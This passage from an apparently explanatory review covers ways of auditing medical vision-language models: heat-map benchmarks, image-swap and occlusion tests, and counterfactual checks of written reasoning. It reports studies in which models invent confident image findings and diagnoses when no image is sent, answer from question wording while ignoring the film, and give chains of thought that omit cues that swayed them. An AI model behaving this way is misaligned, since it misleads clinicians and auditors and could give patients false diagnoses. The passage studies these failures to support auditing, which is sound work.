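When the models gave reasoning with their answers, each method had to explain the probability of the whole reply. Xiong and colleagues report that many existing methods did substantially worse than on direct answers. On ImaGenome, the overlap of GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 30.5% to 23.7%, while MedFocus scored 53.0%, close to its result for direct answers. MedFocus's average across models, weighted by number of cases, comes to about 10% on VinDr-CXR and 27% on PadChest-GR, both lower than for direct answers. Different cases passed the filters in the two modes, so the reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

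When the models reasoned first, MedFocus also found at least one important region more often. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to use anatomical evidence more consistently. A simpler explanation is that the formula adds up falls over all tokens and ignores rises, so many tiny changes in a long reply can produce a large total. An average fall of 0.003 over 100 tokens is enough to pass the threshold, even if the final answer is as probable as before.

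The same calculation shows which words become less probable when a region is removed. In one example, early words depended on the lungs and later, more specific ones on the heart. But the model receives its original reasoning along with the edited X-ray, so a final "Yes" may stay probable because the preceding text supports it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not let the model write a new reply after each change, and suggest this as an extension.

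### Which films the filters remove

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a pneumothorax question only because of a chest drain. If RadEdit restores the lung and leaves the drain, the answer stays "Yes" and the second filter removes the film. That filter also removes the film if either the lung or the drain alone is enough for a "Yes". If the model needs both, and the drain lies outside the box, the third filter will probably remove the film. MedGround-Bench therefore leaves out many of the films that an auditor most needs to have explained.

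Xiong and colleagues reply that the filters are meant only to find films on which the box is a reliable target, not to reconstruct everything a model does. They accept that a model may also use evidence outside the box. This approach is reasonable for comparing methods, and it makes failure on these films more informative than success. It also means a map can lose precision for marking evidence outside the box that the model used.

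The filters also exclude wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues argue that the right explanation of a wrong answer is ambiguous and that wrong answers need different methods. The radiologist's box doesn't show why a model missed a finding or reported one that wasn't there. But edits could still show which change reverses a wrong answer, and auditors often examine a model because of its errors.

### Whether the edits can be trusted

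Pérez-García and colleagues warn that generative editing can't rule out unwanted changes, and that a changed output may only reflect a poor edit. The risk is greatest for features that usually occur together. When they asked an earlier editing method to remove the pneumothorax, it also removed the chest drain, so they marked the drain as an area to keep. Xiong and colleagues describe giving RadEdit the area to change but mention no protected area. If a drain crosses the area to change, the edit might remove it along with the collapsed lung. The model's answer could then change because the drain was removed, and the film would enter the benchmark as a case in which the lung mattered.

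Some films may also pass by chance. If each edit changed a model's answer at random one time in ten, 8% of correctly answered films would pass the remaining filters (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). For direct answers, about 10% passed. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the results on ImaGenome, where 24% and 34% of correctly answered films passed for the two MedGemma models, compared with 4% to 15% for the general models. On the other two collections the rates were 5% to 13%, so chance could account for more of the cases there. Repeating the second filter with a randomly placed box of the same size would give a better estimate of how many films pass by chance.

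### Boxes that suit the winning method

The reference boxes in ImaGenome are coarser than the phrase "expert-annotated region" suggests. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, produced most of them automatically. One program located up to 29 anatomical structures on each X-ray, and another linked findings in the radiologist's report to those structures. People checked and corrected the results for a subset of 500 patients. Because each box marks a structure, a box for fluid in the left lung may enclose the whole lung.

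MedFocus chooses among 11 of these same structures and copies their outlines from an ImaGenome film, so on ImaGenome the regions it can select have much the same shapes as the correct ones. Its overlap there was 15 points higher than that of gradient-weighted attention, compared with 10 points higher on PadChest-GR and 7 on VinDr-CXR. On VinDr-CXR, it beat occlusion by only 1.2 points. When the model answered directly on ImaGenome, the selected region included the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%. A control that always marked both lungs, without using the model, would show how much of the score comes from anatomy alone.

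MedFocus and the benchmark also define evidence the same way, as a region whose removal changes the answer. Gradient methods instead measure the effect of very small changes, so the benchmark puts them at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues point out that no method has access to the reference boxes or the edited films, and that methods which alter the image choose their own regions. Their ablation also suggests that similarity to the benchmark doesn't explain the result. If it did, the version of MedFocus that uses RadEdit should have scored highest, but it scored lower than the version that uses black rectangles.

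The shared idea is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know what the answer depended on. But occlusion and RISE also use it, so part of MedFocus's lead over them must come from the size of what it hides. Occlusion hid 8 × 8 pixel patches of 224 × 224 pixel X-rays, about 0.1% of the area. Hiding such a small part of a large finding may not change the answer, because the rest of the finding is still visible.

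Large regions can be too coarse to isolate small features. When Xiong and colleagues asked about small nodules or metal objects, MedFocus tended to mark a whole lung or most of the chest. They attribute this to the list of regions and say users could add smaller ones if reliable outlines exist. A rectangle over a collapsed lung would also hide much of any chest drain, so an auditor would have to outline the drain and hide it separately.

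## Swapping, hiding and removing medical images

A heat map shows which part of an image mattered, so an auditor should first check whether the image mattered at all. If a model gives the same answer whatever film it receives, no region of the film can be the reason for the answer. The auditor can test this by replacing the whole film. Each replacement takes only one more run of the model, and the test requires no access to the weights and no boxes drawn by radiologists.

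In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes/no questions and then changed only the image. In 452 questions, the finding was present and a radiologist had marked it with a box. Another 1,400 used 100 normal films and, for each of 13 findings, 50 films with the finding and 50 without it. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the film, and 576 of those sentences contained an inserted error.

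Five of the systems were VLMs. Two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image. The researchers altered the films in eight ways:

- Two swaps replaced the film with another patient's, which had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one.
- Three occlusions put a black rectangle over the radiologist's box, in a far corner, or at a matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest.
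- Three replacements gave the system no image, random noise or a photograph of a cat.

### What the two swaps measure

Lotfinia and colleagues base their three swap measures on questions about whether a finding is present, and count only the questions that a system answered correctly with the original film.

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
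- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), or how much more often answers change when the label changes than when it doesn't.

Mistral-Small-4-119B had a UAR of 86.4%, so 13.6% of its correct answers changed even though the new film had the same label. Its OFR was 15.0%, so the premium is 15.0 − 13.6 = 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 3.9). The image affected the model's answers, but those answers did not follow the finding.

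OFR alone would be misleading. A system that answered by coin toss would change half its answers after either swap. Its OFR of 50% would be similar to that of the better models, but its premium would be zero.

| System | Input | Accuracy (%) | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | SSP (points) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses image |
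| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Text | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses image |

The accuracy figures cover all the questions, except for the classifier, which could answer only the 1,852 about whether a finding was present. A system "uses the image" if its premium is reliably above zero and "ignores the image" if no correct answer changes after either swap. Any other system is "unstable". Lotfinia and colleagues set this rule before they ran the opposite-label swap. All eight systems stayed in the same categories on 1,380 questions about films from a second hospital, although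 the two text-only models could not have changed category.

LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to every question. But Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted copy of LLaVA-Med and a compressed copy of Mistral and did not compare either copy with its reference version, so the faults could be specific to those copies.

The premium can also be read as a measure of accuracy. An answer is correct for the new film if it stays the same after a same-label swap or changes after an opposite-label swap. Gemma's premium of 30.9 means it was right on about 65% of the replacement films, compared with the 50% a constant answer would get.

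A system that uses the image may not be using the finding itself. The researchers matched replacement films only on the label, so other features could change too. If most films with a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, an opposite-label swap will usually remove both, and a model that detects only drains will pass the test. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that answers may depend on devices or other features that accompany a finding. When they kept only the questions for which all three films had the same view (front to back or back to front), the premiums of the four image-using systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. These were different sets of questions, so the view may not explain the whole drop.

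### High accuracy without a film

MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without receiving a film, higher than two of the models that received one. That score excludes 251 questions about report sentences that it declined to answer. If every missing answer counts as wrong, its score falls to 49.8%, still higher than Mistral's or LLaVA-Med's.

It did so by answering "Yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma, but always answering "Yes" would have scored 100%. On the 1,400 questions with a more even mix, it scored 46.4%.

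Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a system's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" with its accuracy on those whose answer is "No", so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that require the film, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4% and the text-only model's was 53.0%. Gemma's lead over the text-only model was 10.4 points on the questions that both answered, Qwen's was 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5's was 4.6. The film helped these models only a little. On the questions about report sentences, neither Gemma nor Qwen was measurably better than the text-only model.

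### Hiding the marked region

A black rectangle over the radiologist's box changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. A rectangle of the same size at the mirrored position changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%. Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the second effect from the first, using the same cases for both, which leaves 18 to 20 percentage points for MedGemma-1.5 and Gemma and 4 for Qwen. Much of Qwen's apparent dependence on the marked region may therefore have been a reaction to a rectangle anywhere on the chest. The correction can be too large, because the mirrored rectangle may hide real evidence when a disease affects both lungs.

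Covering the box with a rectangle changed only 6.3% of the correct answers from the RAD-DINO classifier, whose only input is the image. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a system ignores the image. Some evidence may lie outside the box, and in 176 of the 452 cases the finding had other boxes that stayed visible. Two radiologists also reviewed 120 of the boxes and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding.

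Confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 99.7% for those that didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. Some of this gap is expected because a yes/no answer changes only when its probability falls below one half, and a less confident answer starts closer to that threshold. An auditor can't tell from high confidence whether the model used the finding.

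### Radiologists reading the same films

Two radiologists read 200 of the films, half of them with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the images scored lower mostly because of false alarms, answering "Yes" for 40% to 49% of the films without the finding. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw the films at 512 × 512 pixels, while the systems saw them at 224 × 224.

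On another 80 films, all of which showed the finding, three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "Yes" every time. A test gives little support to the claim that a model outperforms radiologists unless it includes films without the finding.

The radiologists also read films with the marked region hidden and were told to judge from the rest of the image if necessary. Hiding the region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The three image-using VLMs fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. Both radiologists were clearly looking at the films, even the one with the low rate, so there is no obvious rate that a model should reach.

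A more worrying difference appeared on the 50 films where one of the radiologists considered the box accurate. Hiding the boxed area changed 62.2% of one radiologist's correct answers and 24.4% of the other's, both well above their overall rates, compared with 18.9% to 35.9% of the models'. The models may have relied more on evidence elsewhere in the film, though about 45 answers per radiologist are too few to be sure.

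### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model that receives no image may describe one anyway, a response that Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call a mirage. In *Mirage*, they sent commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images in 20 categories without attaching any images. The models gave confident visual descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for signs of a stroke on a brain scan, Gemini-3-Pro reported a large bright area in the left half of the brain and diagnosed a stroke.

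The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat applications than through their programming interfaces, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment. An auditor should therefore test the exact prompt and software that a hospital will use.

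The researchers told Gemini-3-Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It reported diseases more often than normal results, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. If a hospital's software sent the same note after an upload failed, the patient could receive an urgent false diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. These percentages include lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 75% on yes/no questions with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

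Random guessing can't fully explain accuracy without images, however. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with five possible answers, guessing would score about 20%, but GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 62% with them. The paper states that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the amount that images added, but its own counts contain exceptions. For example, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

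Their most striking result comes from a small language model that can't process images, which they trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This is strong evidence that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording and structure of the questions. Neither the VLMs nor the radiologists had gone through this training, so the result doesn't show that the VLMs exploit the same patterns.

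GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On one benchmark, which covers 30 subjects, it scored lower with this prompt in 23 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different modes, but say that they haven't identified the mechanism. An auditor who tells the model that the image is missing may underestimate how often it can answer from the text.

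Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from random choice. The cleaning selects questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer, so the new score is a biased estimate of a model's visual ability. They recommend the method only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

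### Newer tests and possible remedies

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers when OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". Audits often demand a one-word answer, which makes it hard for a model to report that a medical image is missing.

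Later studies found that the behaviour is widespread. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples. They used a separate image-matching model to check whether the picture fitted the question, and withheld the answer if it didn't. This lowered the rate to 7.5%.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on how developers train these models. The usual training loss penalises wrong answers. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, then

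lowest loss without using the image − lowest loss using it = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the question makes the answer easy to predict, the image adds little information, so training does little to make the model use it. Training data also rarely contain missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

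Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained ten models, in 15 runs, on questions paired with blank or wrong images, where the correct response was to decline. Training reduced the share of these inputs that produced mirages from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest film. In four runs with one model, training also led it to decline to answer for 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images. Noticing a missing film is useful for safety, but a model that can do so may still answer from the text when the film is there.

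### Stable answers that don't depend on the film

Hospitals may also test whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, point out that a model can pass this test by ignoring the film. They sort each answer by whether it survives rewording and whether it changes when they remove the image:

| | Changes without the image | Same without the image |
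|---|---|---|
| Same after rewording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Changes after rewording | Fragile | Worst |

They tested two medical VLMs, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, along with versions they had trained to answer consistently. The next table shows the percentage of answers in each group for PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. The last column combines the "Dangerous" and "Worst" groups.

| Model | Changes after rewording | Dangerous | Same without the image |
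|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 81.7 | 9.1 | 42.9 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers trained | 43.6 | 53.8 | 71.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | 23.8 | 60.7 | 78.5 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 25.4 | 44.7 | 64.9 |

Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between how often answers change after rewording and the "Dangerous" share, across ten combinations of model and dataset. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. An answer counts as "Dangerous" only if it stays the same after rewording, so if 81.7% of answers change, the "Dangerous" share can't exceed 18.3%. The last column doesn't have this problem, and it supports their concern about MedGemma, because as training made the answers more stable, more of them stayed the same without the film. LLaVA-Rad moved in the opposite direction on both measures.

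The category names are also misleading about accuracy. For the original MedGemma-4B, 96.2% of the "Dangerous" answers were correct, compared with 6.2% of the "Ideal" ones. The correct answer is "Yes" for 81% of PadChest questions. If the model tends to say "Yes" without an image, an answer that depends on the image will usually be "No" and usually wrong, which can happen because the model misread the image.

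A film can also affect a model without changing its answer. Removing the image shifted LLaVA-Rad's probabilities in nearly every case, but not far enough to change the answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan instead showed the models other patients' films, 3% to 22% of "Dangerous" answers changed, depending on the model. They suggest running every question once without the image, which is a sensible way to find suspicious answers, but a single run can't establish whether an answer depended on the image.

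Training for accuracy can have a similar side effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist studied models rewarded during training for correct answers to medical questions. On one benchmark, a version trained on text alone and a version trained on images and text both scored 63%, but the text-only version kept 81% of its performance when the images were blank. The models made claims about what the image showed in 68% to 74% of their responses. Zafar and colleagues classify 38% to 43% as ungrounded because the answer stayed the same when the image changed. An unchanged answer is a reason for suspicion, but a model could have seen the feature it described and still given the same answer without it.

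### Holding the written reasons fixed

Removing an image is harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasons first, because the image can influence the answer through those reasons. Jang, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that read retinal scans and choose whether to continue or stop a course of eye injections. Each model saw the real scan and wrote a rationale. The researchers then scored the choice twice with that same rationale, once with the real scan and once with a plain grey image:

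direct effect = Y(real scan, real rationale) − Y(grey image, real rationale)

where Y is the model's score for "continue".

The study tested whether the direct effect separated eyes labelled "continue" from those labelled "stop", using 22 combinations of model, training and prompt on up to 69 eyes. In 21 combinations, the confidence interval for the AUC included 0.5, the value expected from guessing. In the other, the AUC was 0.354, so the effect tended to point the wrong way, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

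It would be easy to conclude that the models ignored the scans, but Jang and colleagues are careful not to. Suppose that the four possible combinations of image and rationale gave these scores:

| | Rationale from the real scan | Rationale from the grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Real scan | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Grey image | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The direct effect is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. But if the grey image replaces the scan from the start, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The other 0.58 comes from the change in the rationale, which the audit prevents by holding the rationale fixed. In the right-hand column, where the rationale contains no information from the scan, the scan has a direct effect of 0.40. The scan and the rationale are redundant here, so removing the scan barely changes the score when the informative rationale stays in place. Jang and colleagues propose testing all four combinations in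 future work.

The test also measures whether the scan's effect matched the correct label, not just whether the scan had an effect. Replacing the scan with a grey image changed the scores of two of the three models considerably, but not consistently in the right direction. The models could use the scans for at least one other task. One version of Qwen3.6-27B detected a particular kind of bulge beneath the retina with a balanced accuracy of 0.93, which fell to 0.50 with the grey image.

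### How the replacement affects the result

A model can appear to depend on the image or not, depending on what replaces it. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers when the image was removed. When noise or the cat photograph replaced the image, it and the other two image-using VLMs kept only 25.1% to 41.3%, because they either answered "No" or gave no answer. They therefore lost every correct "Yes" but kept each correct "No" unless they gave no answer, so an unchanged "No" is not evidence that the model had ignored the original film.

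By contrast, the RAD-DINO classifier answered "Yes" to most of the noise images and cat photographs. It kept about 65% of its correct answers under both conditions. Because it takes no text input, those unchanged answers can't mean that it ignores images.

Another patient's film is a more natural input, but if the patient is chosen at random, the correct answer often stays the same. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, found that a random swap changed 19.6% of MedGemma-27B's answers and 30.8% of MedGemma-4B's. They read a low rate of change as a sign that a model ignores the image. But if 10% of patients have a finding, two random patients have the same correct answer 82% of the time, so a perfect model would change only 18% of its answers. Their grey-image test does support this reading, with 85.0% of the larger model's answers and 66.4% of the smaller one's unchanged. Lotfinia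 and colleagues avoid the problem with random swaps by controlling the label.

| Replacement | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The model may have used only the text, or its default answer may match what it saw in the film | The film may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the missing input |
| Grey, black or noise | The default answer may match | The lost evidence may have mattered, or the strange picture may have confused the model |
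| Another patient, same label | The model may use the finding, or may ignore the image | The model may use something else in the film, or may have misread one of the films |
| Another patient, opposite label | The model may ignore the image, or may have misread the new film | Something in the film mattered, but not necessarily the finding |

Of these tests, the opposite-label swap gives the clearest evidence that a model uses the image, provided the auditor also runs the same-label swap to see how often answers change when the label stays the same.

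### From average behaviour to one patient

These rates describe a model's average behaviour, so an auditor can't read them as the share of patients whose films affected the answer. Gemma kept 46.4% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap, but this doesn't mean that 46.4% of them were made without using the film. A model could base every answer on the film but read only 65% of films correctly. After the swap, it would misread 35% of the new films and so keep 35% of its correct answers.

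For one patient, a changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a change after a swap proves that the answer depended on which image it was given. An unchanged answer could mean that the text was enough, that the new image contained similar evidence, or that the model misread the new image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a model's answer to a real image by comparing it with the answer to the same question without the image. The paper treats this label as only a proxy, because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image.

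An auditor can learn more about one answer by trying many replacement images. Suppose the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a patient has pneumothorax, and the auditor repeats the question with 20 randomly chosen films from patients without it. If all 20 answers are still "Yes", the auditor can be 95% confident that the model would answer "No" for fewer than 14% of such films. The original "Yes" would then be weak evidence about the patient. If 18 of the answers change to "No", something in the original film probably led to the "Yes".

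To find out whether that something was the chest drain, the auditor needs different films. They could use films from 20 patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, and from 20 who have neither. If the model outputs "Yes" for most of the first group and few of the second, the drain is the likely reason. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as being sicker, so it would be useful to also test an edited copy of the original patient's film.

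## Testing written explanations by changing what they cite

A written explanation is easier to test than a heat map because it can name a pleural line and a chest drain separately, even where a heat map would highlight one area containing both. If MedGemma writes that it sees a pleural line, an auditor can erase the line from the film and ask the question again. If the reasoning came before the answer, the auditor can also leave the film unchanged, change the sentence to "there is no pleural line", and see which answer the model gives.

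Changing the input tests whether an explanation reports what the answer depended on, while changing the written reasoning tests whether the answer depends on that reasoning. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might write "pleural line" whenever it detects a drain, and then answer "Yes" because it wrote "pleural line". Editing the reasoning would change the answer, even though the reasoning misreports what the model detected in the film.

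### Planted cues in chest X-ray questions

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) asked six VLMs questions about chest X-rays, planted cues in the text or the image, and examined the models' chains of thought. The cues included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a bounding box, according to *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026).

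An automatic evaluator scored the reasoning for clinical fidelity (whether it is clinically sound), causal attribution (whether it acknowledges the influence of a cue), and confidence calibration (whether its tone is suitably confident). Four radiologists also rated the reasoning. The table gives the published scores for proprietary and open models, and the radiologists' agreement with the evaluator, measured by Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

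| Axis | Agreement with radiologists | Proprietary models (%) | Open models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| Causal attribution | 0.670 | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| Confidence calibration | 0.091 | – | – |

Without ties, a tau of 0.670 would mean that the evaluator and a radiologist order about 84% of pairs the same way. The figure would be 69% for fidelity and 55%, close to chance, for confidence. All three tau values fall within the range of agreement among radiologists. The confidence value does so mostly because radiologists agree little about tone, and Moll and colleagues report this axis with caution. Agreement with radiologists shows only that the evaluator rates the text much as they do, not that the text is faithful.

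The proprietary models' lead on fidelity was small and did not hold in every comparison. The gap in attribution was much larger. Some open models matched the proprietary ones in accuracy, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would have missed this gap. But a low attribution score is not always a fault, because there is no influence to report when a model ignores a fake opinion. The score is easiest to interpret when it covers only cases where the cue changed the answer.

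Text cues shifted the explanations more than visual cues did. Similarly, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that VLMs mention visual biases in their reasoning less often than textual ones. This is a concern for medical imaging, where shortcuts such as chest drains are visual. However, planted text is often more conspicuous than a planted mark, and *Beyond What They Say* (2026) cautions that such comparisons apply only to the cues tested.

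### Acknowledging a cue and using the image

Suppose the prompt for a normal film includes a false note that a radiologist suspects a pneumothorax. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "The radiologist suspects a pneumothorax, so yes."
- "There is a visible pleural line, so yes."
- "The radiologist suspects a pneumothorax, but the lung reaches the chest wall, so no."

The first and third replies both acknowledge the note, but only the third shows any sign that the model used the film. The second leaves out the note, which likely influenced it, and instead cites a finding that isn't there. Moll and colleagues conclude that acknowledging a cue does not ensure that the reasoning is based on the image. To check the third reply, an auditor could keep the note and replace the film with one that shows a pneumothorax. If the model still writes that the lung reaches the chest wall, it probably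 didn't use the film.

A model can also acknowledge a misleading cue and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, adding a misleading text cue could lead models to acknowledge cues more often and to make more of the errors that the cue suggested. An explanation that acknowledges the cue behind a wrong answer is still useful to an auditor, because it shows where the error came from.

An explanation that doesn't mention a cue is harder to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation may leave out a hint because it is incomplete, not unfaithful. The researchers sampled 128 chains of thought per question from language models and estimated how often at least one of k samples would mention the hint. The rate for one model, Gemma-3-4B, rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 samples when the hint was a professor's opinion. Extra samples made little difference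 for hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

Sampling repeatedly is an easy way to find influences that a single explanation omits. The single explanation is still incomplete, though, and a doctor who reads only that reply won't see what the others disclose.

### Editing the features that an explanation cites

Planted cues test whether a model reports an influence that the auditor chose. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, instead take the feature to be tested from the model's own explanation. Their method, EDCT, has four stages:

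1. Ask the model a question about a picture, and then ask for its reasons. In one example the question was "What sport is this?" The model answered "Rugby" and named the oval ball as the most important clue.
2. Have a language model extract the cited feature, here the shape of the ball.
3. Have an image editor change that feature and leave the rest alone. The editor replaced the rugby ball with a round soccer ball.
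4. Ask the model again, and have a language model judge the new reply. The model still answered "Rugby" and still described the ball as oval.

The judge gives 1 or 0 for answer consistency, which is whether the new answer fits the edit, and 1 or 0 for explanation consistency, which is whether the new explanation reflects it. The score for the picture is the product:

score = answer consistency × explanation consistency

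A model therefore gets credit only if both parts fit the edited picture. The rugby reply scored 0. Ding and colleagues ran the test on 120 pictures of everyday scenes, with one edit each. The table's last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Answer consistent | Explanation consistent | Score | Neither consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
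| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 | 0.277 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.275 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.219 |

The score is the average of the products, so multiplying the two averages gives the wrong result. For Gemini, multiplying them would give 0.712 × 0.743 = 0.529. The real score is higher because the two kinds of failure tend to happen on the same pictures.

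For every model, more than half of the failures were cases where neither the answer nor the explanation fitted the edit. In the rugby reply, for example, the answer and the explanation agree with each other, but both are wrong about the ball. If the model took the ball to be oval because the rest of the scene looked like rugby, its explanation might faithfully report a mistake in perception. An auditor should still object to a model that overlooks the edit, but the fault may lie in its vision rather than its explanation.

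A pass is also ambiguous. In another example, the editor gave an ordinary cat Siamese markings, and the model changed both the breed it named and its reasons. Any model that describes pictures accurately would do that, whatever had determined its first answer. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), which uses a later version of the test, therefore treats a failure as evidence of a gap in faithfulness and a pass as showing only that the test found no inconsistency.

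### When other evidence is enough

A model's answer can correctly stay the same after a feature it cited is removed. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen should still recognise it without the headlights. The original EDCT instructions required the judge to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency, which penalises a model whenever it cites one of several sufficient reasons. Medical findings often have several signs. For example, a collapsed lung can show both a pleural line and a dark space beside it, so erasing the line need not change the diagnosis.

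*EDCT-Bench* corrects this by having the judge accept an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the altered feature. On 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, Gemini 2.5 Flash again led with 0.600, and five open models scored between 0.435 and 0.566. Even Gemini scored only 0.433 on the spatial questions, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to its performance on a particular kind of task.

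The new rule makes the judge's task harder. The published prompts give the judge the question, both replies and the editing instructions, but not the pictures, so it must infer from text whether enough evidence remains. For a chest film, an auditor would do better to have a radiologist decide in advance what the edited film supports. The auditor could also edit the pleural line and the dark space together, so that the model could not rely on one when the other disappears.

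### Whether the edit changed only the cited feature

*EDCT-Bench* also checks where each edit took effect. It requires changes in more than 10% of the target area and less than 30% of the area outside it. These limits catch edits that missed their target or changed the whole scene. If an edit fails, the software retries it once and drops the test if it fails again. The limits are loose for an X-ray, where 30% of the remaining area could contain much of a lung. They also don't check what changed, so an edit that erased a chest drain along with the collapsed lung beneath it could still pass.

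EDCT can miss a cause that the explanation never names. If a model needs both the pleural line and the drain to answer "Yes" but mentions only the line, erasing the line changes the answer and the explanation passes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) provides a more informative control by erasing objects whether or not any explanation has mentioned them. One model chose an object in the picture and another erased it. The researchers then checked whether the explanations named objects whose removal changed the answer.

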